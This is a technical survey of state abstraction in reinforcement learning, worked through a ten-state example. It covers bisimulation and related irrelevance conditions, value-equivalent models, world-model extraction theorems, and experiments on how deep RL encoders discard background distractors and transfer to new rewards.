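The original reward gives seven classes and the reversed reward gives six, but preserving values under both requires eight. The reversed reward separates B′ from A-red, A-green and B, and the original reward separates it from F and End, so it needs its own class. Adding the lamp task separates A-red from A-green, which makes nine classes. Only A-red and B still share a class, and bisimulation separates them under the original reward.

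Adding rewards doesn't necessarily add distinctions. Infinitely many reward functions assign the same rewards in A-red and A-green. Both states lead to End whatever the agent does, so an abstraction that merges only these two is model-irrelevant for every one of those reward functions. But a single reward function can separate all ten states, as the shaped one with potentials from 10 to 90 does.

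If the set contains every possible reward, no two states can merge. To prove this, take any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a reward of 1 for every action in $s_1$ and 0 everywhere else. The agent collects 1 as soon as it acts in $s_1$, so $V^*(s_1) \ge 1$. From any other state it collects nothing now, so that state's value is at most $\gamma$ times the highest value of any state. Since $\gamma < 1$, no state other than $s_1$ can have the highest value. Starting from $s_2$, the agent can do no better than reach $s_1$ at the next step, and so

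$$V^*(s_2) \le \gamma\, V^*(s_1) < V^*(s_1)$$

States with different optimal values can't have the same $Q^*$ for every action, so $Q^*$-irrelevance keeps $s_1$ and $s_2$ apart. So do the two stricter conditions and $a^*$-irrelevance, which requires the best action to have the same value. The proof needs only one reward per state, so ten simple tasks rule out every merger in the example.

This argument doesn't cover $\pi^*$-irrelevance, because the best action could still be the same in both states. To cover it, we can choose any policy that goes left in $s_1$ and right in $s_2$, and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action. Following the policy then earns the maximum reward at every step, and each departure loses a reward of 1 that the agent can't make up later. The two states therefore have different best actions, so they can't merge under $\pi^*$-irrelevance either.

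### Tasks drawn from a distribution

An agent is unlikely to face every possible reward. *Toward Good Abstractions for Lifelong Learning* (Abel, Arumugam and colleagues) studies an agent that faces a long series of tasks with the same transitions. After a set number of steps, the environment draws a new reward function from an unknown distribution.

They look for an abstraction that is right for most tasks. The method samples some tasks, solves each exactly, and notes which pairs of states could have merged in each. It then merges the pairs that could have merged in nearly all of them. For a tolerance $\delta$, the number of tasks it needs is

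$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\delta^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ this is 600 tasks, and with $\delta = 0.05$ it is 2,952. The theorem gives $(1-\delta)^2$ as the probability of a wrong merger, but the proof derives it as the probability of avoiding one, which is 0.81 when $\delta = 0.1$. The bound also applies only to a single pair of states. Ten states form 45 pairs, and the chance of at least one error among them can be much higher.

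An abstraction of this kind can discard detail that a rare task needs. If the lamp task makes up 1% of tasks and the original reward the other 99%, a tolerance of 0.1 will almost certainly merge the lamp colours. The agent then loses 0.5 each time the lamp task starts in one of the two A states, or 0.005 on average across all tasks that start there. The method would still merge the colours if the lamp task's reward were 1,000 instead of 1, because it measures how often two states differ and not how much reward depends on the difference.

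Approximate merging can give different blocks depending on the order of the states. Abel and colleagues avoid this by dividing the range of possible values into fixed buckets and merging two states if their $Q^*$ values fall in the same bucket for every action. This relation is transitive, so the coarsest abstraction is unique, and computing it takes a number of comparisons proportional to $|S|^2$. However, two nearly equal values may fall in different buckets, which keeps their states from being merged.

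Even so, these abstractions rarely helped in their experiments. Q-learning with the merged states improved consistently only in a simple grid where the goal could be anywhere in the top row. In a grid of four connected rooms, it did no better than ordinary Q-learning. Abel and colleagues suggest that the agent spent most of its time inside one large abstract state, which made exploring no easier and spread any reward it found over many different situations. Performance improved when they also gave the agent longer actions that carried it from one abstract state to the next.

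A later paper, *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, reports that combining the two ideas reduces the experience an agent needs in simple domains, but also finds cases where state abstraction makes performance worse. Solving hundreds of tasks exactly takes a lot of initial computation. Abel writes that a good abstraction should be easy to compute, allow fast learning and support near-optimal behaviour, and shows that any two of these are trivial to achieve without the third.

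### Merging pairs of states and goals

Many robot tasks require the robot to bring about a particular state. A goal-conditioned agent receives this goal as an extra input. Its reward is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so each goal defines a different reward function.

In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) merge state-goal pairs rather than states that are equivalent under every goal. They apply the conditions of bisimulation to these pairs, with each pair's goal determining its reward.

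In the ten-state example, the pairs B with goal C, B′ with goal C′ and F with goal A-red belong to one such class. In each, going left reaches the goal at the next step, and going right makes it unreachable. B, B′ and F are in different bisimulation classes under the original reward, but these three pairs can merge because the agent needs to know only how its state relates to the goal, not which state it is in.

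To implement this in a neural network, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train an encoder $\phi(s,g)$ on state-goal pairs so that distances between its outputs match the bisimulation distance under the current policy. They train a second encoder $\psi(s)$ on single states so that $\psi(g) - \psi(s)$ matches $\phi(s,g)$ up to a constant. Adding the output of $\phi$ for an example task to the output of $\psi$ for a new state then gives an estimate of the corresponding goal. If the example shows a robot closing a red drawer, the sum should represent a closed drawer in the new scene, even if that drawer is blue and in a different place.

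They tested this on a simulated robot arm with drawers and a button, giving it an example of an analogous task instead of the goal itself. The method succeeded 40% of the time, against 28% for the best alternative. With unrelated video playing in the background, the rates fell to 30% and 15%. When the robot received the actual goal, the advantage was less consistent. Without background video, the method came first in the task with one drawer, but an encoder trained to reconstruct images beat it by 52% to 44% in the task that added a button and a second drawer.

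The encoder for single states has to keep far more detail than the encoder for pairs. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that if every state can be a goal, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, learning with $\psi$ converges to the optimal values for any reward that depends only on the state. This agrees with the proof about all rewards, which also used reward functions that each reward a single state.

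The restriction to state-only rewards excludes the lamp task. Both actions in A-red lead to End, so they are equally good if the reward depends only on the state. Making left better in A-red and right better in A-green requires a reward that depends on the action. Sufficiency for any state-only reward therefore doesn't guarantee sufficiency when actions themselves are rewarded or penalized.

*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) compares state-goal pairs by the actions recorded for them in a dataset instead of by their rewards. Two pairs are close if their recorded actions are similar and the pairs that follow them are also close. Reward shaping therefore can't change this distance.

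Abbasfar and colleagues aim to learn skills that work in a new layout after training in only one. For example, moving a kettle from a cupboard to the stove should not depend on whether the microwave door is open, but an agent that has only seen the door closed may come to rely on its being closed. They therefore train a further encoder that puts states close together if actions have similar effects in them, and they give each skill only that encoder's output. The encoder is meant to discard the layout, which a method that learns to cover the training environment would tend to keep.

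### Models that only need to give the right values

Model-based agents can also ignore whatever their task doesn't need. A model usually aims to predict the next state correctly, but an agent that plans with values only needs the model to give correct values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, a model with rewards $r$ and transitions $p$ produces the update

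$$T_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')\Big)$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose a model of the ten-state example wrongly predicts that going left from F leads to B instead of A-red. B and A-red both have an optimal value of 1, so if $V^*$ is the only function used, the false model gives the same updates as the true one under every policy. But if we add the value function for a reward given only in A-red, the two models give different results.

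Each additional policy or function rules out more models. Grimm and colleagues measure what remains by its dimension, which is the number of values needed to pick out one model. If the agent knows the rewards, a transition model has $(|S|-1)|S||A|$ free probabilities, or 180 in the ten-state example. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, each set independent in a suitable sense, the dimension is at most

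$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

At most $|A|$ policies can be independent in this sense, and two are enough in the example because one can always go left and the other always right. The bound is then $200 - 20k$. Five functions leave at most 100 dimensions, and ten leave none, so only the true model remains. One function leaves the bound at 180, which is no reduction, because that function might be constant, and a constant function has the same average whichever states the agent reaches.

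In this framework, functions take the place of the rewards discussed earlier, since each new reward brings new value functions. But the functions don't have to be the values of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the arbitrary functions and requires only that the model give each policy its true value. Many models can meet this requirement even if it covers every policy.

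In one such model of the ten-state example, going left from B gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task. In the real environment, going left leads to C, where the reward is 2. Under any policy, the value of B equals the probability of going left in both the model and the real environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in any model of this kind is also optimal in the real environment. The model omits the delay before the reward, which is the same detail that $Q^\pi$-irrelevance discarded when it merged B with A-red.

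They also prove that a model may give arbitrary dynamics to features that don't affect the value of any policy under consideration, such as the background of an image. A model that sends F to A-green instead of A-red gives correct values for every policy that ignores the lamp, but not for the earlier policy that goes left on red and right on green.

The same paper shows that MuZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, can be understood as reducing an upper bound on errors of this kind. An agent that learns a model therefore doesn't necessarily represent its environment independently of its reward.

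### Recovering the environment from a capable agent

If an agent is competent at enough different goals, its behaviour contains an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing how to extract the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices.

The environment must be finite, its transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must have at least two actions. It sees the full state, acts deterministically, and receives a goal as input. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals string simple goals together in order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can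 also offer a choice between several sequences. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

The method estimates transition probabilities by having the agent bet on a count. Suppose we want to know the probability that going left in some state leads to E. The agent first presses one of two buttons to choose its goal, then goes left in that state 20 times. One goal is to reach E at most $k$ times, and the other is to reach E more than $k$ times. The agent can't influence the count, so a good agent presses the button for the likelier outcome. If the true probability is 0.35, a perfect agent bets on "more than $k$" up to $k = 6$ and switches at $k = 7$, which shows that the probability is close to 7 out of 20.

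More attempts give a sharper estimate. For each transition probability $P$, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is perfect and 0.1 if its success rate may be as low as half the best possible. For a probability of 0.01, the bound at the same depth with a perfect agent is 0.014. This is larger than the probability itself, so the bound allows an estimate of zero for a rare transition. J and K lead to E with probabilities 0.5 and 0.51, and the bound guarantees different estimates for them only once goals are about 20,000 steps deep.

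At depth one the bound is infinite. Richens and colleagues show that a better proof would not help, because no method can narrow down any individual transition probability from the policy of an agent that is optimal at every goal concerning only the next step. The agent's choices show which action is more likely to succeed, but both actions could still be likely to succeed, or both unlikely.

The theorem doesn't apply to the ten-state example, because the agent can never leave End and so can't try anything twice. It would apply if End led back to a randomly chosen state.

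In experiments with random environments of 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's competence assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This means that a general agent's policy must contain the information in a model, however the agent was trained. The agent need not plan with a model or store one in a recognisable form, and they say the theorem doesn't establish how the agent uses the information or what it "knows" in a deeper sense.

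The goals also determine which environment the method recovers. "Reach A-green" depends on the lamp's colour, so an agent that is competent at all goals must take that colour into account. If no goal depends on the lamp, and the lamp affects nothing else, an agent can be perfect at all of them without responding to it. The theorem then applies to the smaller environment with the lamp colours merged. The agent's policy must contain that environment's transition probabilities, but need not contain anything about the lamp.

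Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can act randomly. The agent must now achieve more than half the best possible success rate on every goal. If the requirement were any lower, an agent could meet it by flipping a coin between the two buttons every time, which always achieves at least half the best rate, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

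Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers a choice between just two sequences, such as reaching E three times in a row or missing it five times in a row. The number of goals the agent must master still grows exponentially with depth, but far more slowly than in the original theorem. The error also shrinks faster, as $\log n / n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

A further extension covers agents that can't see the full state. Its result, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive, is that an agent competent at these goals must have the transition probabilities in its policy even if all states look identical. The goals refer to the true states and set no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs knowledge only to decide, at the start, which outcome to bet on. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it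 wouldn't need to know the hidden environment. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

### What a single reward reveals

An agent with only one reward reveals much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much. They consider the goals in the Richens theorem unnatural, and ask instead what we learn about an unknown environment when we see a policy that is optimal for one ordinary reward function. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the answer is exactly

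$$n \log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

For ten states and two actions, this is 10 bits. A deterministic policy is then a list of ten binary choices, so it can't carry more than 10 bits. The theorem shows that, on average over possible environments, it carries all 10.

The proof relies on symmetry. Before seeing the policy, we treat all transition probabilities as equally likely. If one policy is optimal in some environment, we can make another policy optimal by swapping the effects of the actions wherever the two policies differ. Each of the $m^n$ policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments. Ties between policies are so rare that they don't affect the calculation. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one part in $m^n$ and gives us $n \log_2 m$ bits of information.

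The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't constant, whether the agent maximises discounted, total or average reward. We therefore learn the same amount from the policy under any of these rewards, but what we learn depends on the reward. If an agent goes left, we learn that left leads to better states, and the reward determines which states are better.

Harwood and colleagues assume that the agent sees the full state, has no memory, acts deterministically and is exactly optimal. Their assumption about which environments are possible matters most for state abstraction. If all transition probabilities are equally likely, then in nearly every environment every action can lead to every state, and almost no environment has two states with the same $Q^*$. Details that don't affect $Q^*$, such as lamps, wallpaper and passing ducks, therefore practically never occur.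 In an environment known to contain such details, many policies could never be the only optimal one, and we could learn less than $n \log_2 m$ bits from seeing the optimal policy.

The calculation also concerns only the policy, while a Q-learning agent stores values. If we know the reward and the discount factor, we can use each entry in a finished $Q^*$ table to calculate the average value of the states that the action leads to. In the ten-state example, this gives 20 equations for 180 unknown probabilities. The table therefore restricts the possible environments more than the ten left-or-right choices do, but we still can't work out from it whether going left from F leads to A-red or to B.

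## What trained networks keep and discard

A neural network that computes $Q^*$ passes each observation through a series of layers. Only the last layer has to contain action values, and the earlier ones can hold much more information.

Suppose a network computes $Q^*$ exactly. Write $h(s)$ for the vector in one of its layers and $g$ for everything the network does after that layer, so that $Q^*(s,a) = g(h(s),a)$. If two states have the same vector in that layer, then for every action

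$$Q^*(s_1,a) = g(h(s_1),a) = g(h(s_2),a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$$

The layer therefore satisfies $Q^*$-irrelevance. But the same proof works for any layer, and even for the raw input, in which case $g$ is the whole network. A camera image used as its own abstraction is therefore $Q^*$-irrelevant, even though it keeps every visible detail, including the lamp and the wallpaper.

If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, no later layer can separate two observations that already have the same vector, so merging can only increase from layer to layer. At the output, all states with equal $Q^*$ have merged. The theory doesn't determine where between the input and the output they merge, which depends on the network's capacity, architecture and training.

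Even a perfectly trained network can keep detail that doesn't affect the values. A network for the ten-state example could have three units in its last hidden layer. Two hold the values of left and right, the third is 1 if the lamp is green and 0 otherwise, and the output doesn't depend on the third. Every value is correct, so the training error is zero, and further training on that error leaves the network unchanged, with the lamp's colour still in the layer.

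Real networks only approximate $Q^*$. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, two states with the same vector can differ in $Q^*$ by up to $2\varepsilon$, because both true values lie within $\varepsilon$ of the same estimate. A layer that feeds only a policy can discard even more, since it needs to preserve only the best action, as in $\pi^*$-irrelevance.

A trained network rarely maps two observations to exactly the same vector, so experimenters measure how far apart the vectors are or test whether a second network can recover some detail from them. Researchers have used the second method to decode future states from the hidden layers of some model-free agents, which suggests that these layers can hold more than values.

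### Adding a prediction task

In *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues describe $Q^*$-irrelevance as a by-product of ordinary model-free training, in which an encoder and a value function learn together. They put the value networks of classic model-based agents in the same category. Such an agent may have a detailed model, but its value network either doesn't share the model's encoder or learns its own encoder only from returns.

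Many newer methods add a second training task called self-prediction, in which the network predicts the encoder's next output from its current output and the agent's action. Formally, the probability of each next output must depend only on the current output and the action, which is the transition half of model-irrelevance. This requirement alone is trivial to meet, because an encoder that gives every state the same vector always has the same next output.

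Ni and colleagues prove that self-prediction and exact optimal values together imply the reward condition of bisimulation. The reward equals the action's optimal value minus the discounted average value of the next states. The network computes the first term from the encoder's output, and self-prediction means that this output also determines the second. Merged states must therefore have equal rewards, even if nobody trained the network to predict rewards.

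In the ten-state example, $Q^*$-irrelevance alone lets an encoder merge A-red with B. Going left leads from A-red to End, whose optimal values are (0, 0), and from B to C, whose optimal values are (2, 2), so the encoder has to give End and C different vectors. If A-red and B shared a vector, the encoder's output after going left wouldn't be predictable from it, so self-prediction separates them. It also separates B from B′, because C and C′ have different values.

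Ni and colleagues derive a training method from this that adds one loss to a model-free agent, penalising errors in predicting the encoder's next output. A separate copy of the encoder computes the target, and the update treats that target as fixed. Without this precaution, called a stop-gradient, the network could reduce its error by making all its outputs alike.

None of this requires a network to discard the lamp. The self-prediction condition only adds to what an encoder must keep, since the raw state of any MDP satisfies it. Training an encoder to reconstruct its input pushes it to keep even more, because perfect reconstruction is impossible if the encoder merges any two observations.

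### Value learning and policy learning

Two model-free agents can solve the same task but organise their hidden layers differently. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents on a simulated version of a maze built for mice, with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal. One agent used DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and also learns a value function. Their networks had the same architecture apart from the output layers, and both received an overhead image of the maze as input.

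After training, Halvagal and colleagues recorded the hidden vectors for every position and compared two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the positions were equivalent under an MDP homomorphism, which in this maze means they occupied matching places in its branching structure. In the other, the positions shared only a best action. DQN gave similar vectors to equivalent positions and fairly dissimilar ones to positions that shared only a best action, while PPO did the opposite.

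PPO's grouping resembles $\pi^*$-irrelevance, which would put A-red with E because left is best in both. DQN's grouping is harder to interpret because, in this maze, positions that are equivalent under the homomorphism also have equal optimal values, so the network may have organised its layer by value without detecting any symmetry. Similar vectors also don't show that the network has merged the positions. Only 62% of the equivalent pairs share a best action, and for the other 38% the network has to give different outputs to act correctly in both positions.

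About 30% of all pairs share a best action, but only 5% of those are equivalent under the homomorphism, so equivalence can't explain PPO's grouping by action.

DQN also learns from stored past experience, whereas PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To find out which difference mattered, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third model-free agent, Deep SARSA, on a smaller maze. Deep SARSA learns values, like DQN, but from current behaviour, like PPO. Its hidden vectors followed DQN's pattern, which suggests the training objective is the main cause. The same contrast appeared in a pole-balancing task and the video game Pong. In the maze, it emerged before performance had peaked.

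### How much noise gets through

Luo and colleagues directly measured how well encoders filter out distractors. They compared seven methods in 370 combinations of simulated robot-control task and noise. The agent received a list of numbers describing the robot in 20 of the tasks and images in the other 14. The distractors included extra random numbers, still pictures, videos playing behind the robot and flickering pixels.

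All seven methods build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that trains a policy and a value function on a shared encoder. Plain SAC has no other training signal. Several of the others also learn to predict the next encoder output, so they aren't strictly model-free, although they don't use the predictions to plan.

The measure is the denoising factor. Take an observation from the agent's experience and pair it with another that has the same task state but different noise. Let $P$ be the average distance between the encoder's outputs for such pairs, and $N$ the average distance for pairs drawn at random from the agent's experience. Then

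$$\text{DF} = \frac{N - P}{N + P}$$

If noise alone moves the output by 1 on average and random pairs are 3 apart, the factor is 0.5. An encoder scores 1 if noise doesn't change its output at all, and 0 if noise alone moves the output as far as the average distance between random pairs.

An encoder can score highly and still retain the noise. If changing the lamp's colour shifts the output by 0.01 and random pairs are 1 apart, the score is 0.98, but a later layer could still recover the colour exactly. The score also doesn't measure whether the encoder has kept the task state. In the ten-state example, an encoder that separated E from the other nine states but merged those nine would score 1.

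Plain SAC was a strong baseline that stayed competitive even when the test backgrounds were new. In the most widely used benchmark, which plays grey videos behind the robot, changing the videos reduced its performance only slightly, and it did almost as well as with a clean background. An encoder trained only on the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss can therefore become robust to at least some distractors.

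A full agent's score depends on several losses and on its own behaviour, since an agent that often revisits the same task state under different noise can score higher. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on six of the tasks. A SAC agent collected all the data, and a separate encoder that did not affect the agent's behaviour learned from a single loss. The losses tested were the value loss, self-prediction with or without reward prediction, and the losses that several methods use to match behavioural distances such as the bisimulation metric.

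Encoders trained only to match distances filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained on self-prediction. Adding reward prediction helped little. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the score, so the metrics seem to contribute little when the encoder already trains on this simpler task.

Although self-prediction doesn't require an encoder to discard anything, it probably did so well because of the kind of noise in these tasks. The random numbers are drawn afresh at every step, so the current ones don't help predict the next output, and training doesn't push the encoder to respond more strongly to them. This explanation doesn't apply to noise that persists from one step to the next.

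Architecture had an effect as large as that of any loss. Layer normalisation rescales each output vector to a standard mean and spread, and has nothing to do with which states may be merged. DeepMDP combines SAC with self-prediction and reward prediction. In a task where a robotic finger turns an object, adding layer normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, and plain SAC's from 178 to 496. In a running task, however, SAC's score fell from 635 to 535.

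In another test, Luo and colleagues joined the task state and the noise into one vector and multiplied it by a fixed random matrix, so every number the agent received was a mixture of the two. The matrix can be inverted, so the observations contain the same information as before and the coarsest bisimulation is unchanged. But the performance of every agent dropped significantly as the noise grew stronger, so the existence of an abstraction does not guarantee that a network will find it.

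### Deep bisimulation for control

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) popularized training an encoder on bisimulation distances. Its method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC), adds a distance loss to SAC. The loss trains the encoder so that the distance between two observations' vectors matches the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their predicted next vectors. The hypothesis was that this encoder would discard whatever was irrelevant to control, which an encoder trained to reconstruct images can't do.

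Luo and colleagues later compared seven methods, and DBC was consistently the worst. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, tested DBC on a benchmark with moving backgrounds, changing colours and a shifting camera. Its average return was 68, the lowest of all the methods they compared, while the best method reached 701.

Rare rewards are one source of trouble. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, cite a bound on the largest on-policy distance between any two states:

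$$\max_{s,t} d^\pi(s,t) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{s,t} |r_\pi(s) - r_\pi(t)|$$

This version does not scale the two terms. If the agent has found no reward yet, the right side is zero and the loss pulls all the vectors together. The coarsest bisimulation collapses in the same way under a constant reward, but here the collapse happens in a network that still has to learn where the reward is.

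Liang and colleagues replace the measured rewards with random draws from a learned reward predictor that always keeps some uncertainty. Two draws usually differ, so the average distance stays above zero. This prevents collapse but doesn't identify which distinctions matter. Independent draws with the same spread differ by the same average amount whichever states they come from, so the method would also put some distance between A-red and A-green.

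Noise that is correlated over time causes a different failure. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, ran the DBC code in a two-dimensional maze where the encoder received the agent's position and five irrelevant random numbers. When the numbers were independent from step to step, the encoder responded to them far less than to the position, but its response to them rose significantly when each number depended on its previous value.

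An exact solution wouldn't behave this way, because the on-policy distance between observations that differ only in noise is zero as long as the policy ignores the noise. The trained encoder didn't reach that solution. Bastankhah and colleagues trace the problem to the learned transition model, which can predict the next step's noise from the current noise and so predicts different futures for observations that differ only in noise. During training, the sensitivity of the model's predictions to the noise followed nearly the same course as the encoder's. They point out that DBC isn't guaranteed to find the coarsest bisimulation. Noise also persists over time in a background like the ducks and ripples that Efroni and colleagues describe.

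### A bottleneck that removes the background

Freed and colleagues obtained much better results with VIBES, a model-based agent built on Dreamer. Dreamer learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates. Dreamer's encoder has to retain enough detail to reconstruct each image, including the background, but VIBES removes this requirement.

In its place, VIBES trains the encoder so that its output predicts the reward and is as useful for predicting the next output as the agent's entire history of observations and actions. To check the second condition, a separate network is trained to predict the next output from the full history better than the model can from the current output alone. If it does, the encoder has lost information that matters for prediction, and training pushes the encoder to restore it.

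If the encoder can meet both conditions exactly, and the training data covers every history and action, the best solutions are bisimulations, though not necessarily coarse ones. Freed and colleagues state that an encoder which preserves the whole history also meets the conditions, and that the pressure to drop distractors comes from a bottleneck in the architecture. The encoder produces a vector of length 1, to which the network adds a small, fixed amount of random noise. Only a limited number of these vectors can lie far enough apart to remain distinguishable, so encoding background detail leaves less room for information about the task.

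The bottleneck limits how much detail the network keeps, but the training objective also affects which details it discards. Training the encoder to reconstruct images instead, with the same architecture and bottleneck, reduced the average return from 701 to 417.

To see what the encoders had kept, Freed and colleagues looked at images of a simulated robot arm lifting a cube in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each image, they found the five images from other episodes with the most similar internal vectors. If the encoder ignored the scene, about 1.1% of these neighbours would show the same scene by chance.

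| Neighbours with the same background scene | Lift a cube | Turn a tap |
|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 8.0% | 5.6% |
| DreamerV3 | 40.9% | 41.0% |
| Chance | about 1.1% | about 1.1% |

VIBES is much closer to chance than DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, but it hasn't removed the background entirely. Keeping the background did DreamerV3 no obvious harm, apparently because it had capacity to spare. Its average return for lifting the cube was 607 against 562 for VIBES, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, but it had about three times as many parameters. A version of DreamerV3 with about a fifth as many parameters as VIBES reached only 435.

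In Reacher, a task where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the VIBES encoder dropped the overall orientation of the arm and target. It gave similar vectors to images that differed only by a rotation of both about the arm's base. The same joint movements work in both cases and bring the same rewards, so the coarsest bisimulation would merge the two states. A designer who described the state by the joint angles and the target's coordinates would have kept them separate.

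### Dropping detail without a reward

The encoders above used a reward to learn what to ignore, but some encoders learn to ignore distractors without one. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) removes the reward from the on-policy bisimulation distance. Its model-based agent uses a large, pretrained image encoder and learns a smaller encoder on top, which is trained to make the distance between two states match the discounted distance between their predicted successors. In a maze and an object-pushing task, the agent handled new backgrounds better than the same kind of agent without the smaller encoder, even though its vectors were up to ten times smaller.

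With no reward term, the exact solution to this distance equation is zero for every pair of states, so another part of the training has to keep them apart. Toso and colleagues add a loss that penalizes the encoder when its output varies less than a minimum amount. They found that the direction in which the pretrained vectors varied most mainly reflected background and layout, so they designed the loss to preserve variation in other directions. The information that survives therefore depends on the design of this loss as well as on bisimulation.

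Bastankhah and colleagues instead trained agents to maximise empowerment, a measure of how much influence an agent has over its future. The agent learns a set of behaviours, or skills, and a second network uses an early state and a later one to predict which skill the agent was using. The agent does well if its skills lead to recognisably different outcomes. The representations under study come from the encoders that the second network applies to the two states. The agent receives no reward from the environment and doesn't learn to predict the next state.

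A feature that the agent can't influence, and that doesn't affect anything the agent can influence, doesn't help to guess which skill the agent is using. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that at least one set of skills that maximizes empowerment ignores such features. If the agent uses that set and the encoders keep only what helps to guess the skill, the encoders ignore those features too.

They tested this on a maze, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen that the agent sees as images, adding noise that was correlated over time to each. In all three, changing the relevant features made the encoder's output vary at least about 1,000 times as much as changing the noise did. The result held with considerably larger networks, so a tight bottleneck doesn't seem necessary here. They then froze the encoder and trained a new agent on its output with an ordinary reward. In all three environments,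 this agent did substantially better than one that received the raw, noisy state.

In the maze, a linear formula could recover both coordinates of the agent's position almost perfectly from the encoder's output. The theoretical guarantee that nothing relevant to control gets lost holds only under certain assumptions, including deterministic dynamics. Bastankhah and colleagues give an example with random transitions in which the encoders merge two states where the same action has different effects.

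A feature can also be beyond the agent's control and still determine its reward. The target in Reacher is an example, because its position doesn't depend on the arm's movement. Freed and colleagues suspect that so many methods fail at Reacher, an otherwise simple task, because their encoders mainly represent what the agent's actions affect and represent the target poorly. Of the methods compared, only VIBES and a variant of it solved the task, and both require the encoder to predict the reward.

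### Encoders faced with a new reward

An encoder trained with one reward may discard information needed for another. In their maze, Bastankhah and colleagues showed that the reward affected what the DBC encoder represented. When the reward was for approaching a particular point, the encoder responded to both of the agent's coordinates. When the reward depended only on the horizontal coordinate, the encoder became much less sensitive to the vertical one. Freed and colleagues list this dependence on the reward as a limitation of VIBES, whose representation must be relearned when the reward changes.

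In the largest test of transfer, *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) trained model-free DQN agents to reach one goal in a maze on a 15-by-15 grid. Each agent saw the maze and its own position but not the goal. The researchers then froze each agent's encoder and trained a new value network for each of 173 goal locations, including the original. They tested 150 encoders, for a total of 25,950 combinations of encoder and goal.

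The encoders differed in their additional training tasks and in their activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Encoders with the standard function, ReLU, often did very well on goals close to the original one. On distant goals, many of them did significantly worse than a network trained from scratch, and nearly as badly as one with no encoder. Making the ReLU layer 20 times as wide didn't change this pattern.

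Most encoders with another activation function, fuzzy tiling, transferred to both near and distant goals. Fuzzy tiling divides each number's range into 20 bins and switches on only the units for bins near the number's current value. The activation function made more difference than any of the additional tasks.

One of the properties that Wang and colleagues measured was diversity, which they describe as the opposite of specialising in one value function. For each pair of states, let $v$ be the difference in value and $u$ the distance between the encoder's vectors, each divided by its largest observed value. Then

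$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \text{average of } \min\!\left(\frac{v}{u + 0.01},\, 1\right)$$

If two states differ in value by 0.1 and their vectors are also 0.1 apart, the fraction is 0.91, which counts as highly specialised. If their vectors are as far apart as those of any pair, it is about 0.1. For states with exactly equal values, the fraction is zero whether or not the encoder merges them, so the measure can't detect the mergers that $Q^*$-irrelevance allows. It measures a milder tendency for distances between vectors to shrink along with differences in value.

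ReLU encoders with low diversity tended to transfer poorly. Every fuzzy-tiling encoder was more diverse than every ReLU encoder, which may partly explain why the fuzzy-tiling encoders transferred so consistently. But the three best fuzzy-tiling encoders were among the least diverse of their kind, so more diversity wasn't always better. The best encoders of both types made the value function comparatively simple to compute and tended to give similar vectors to states one step apart. These are correlations across many networks, so they don't establish which property caused the better transfer.

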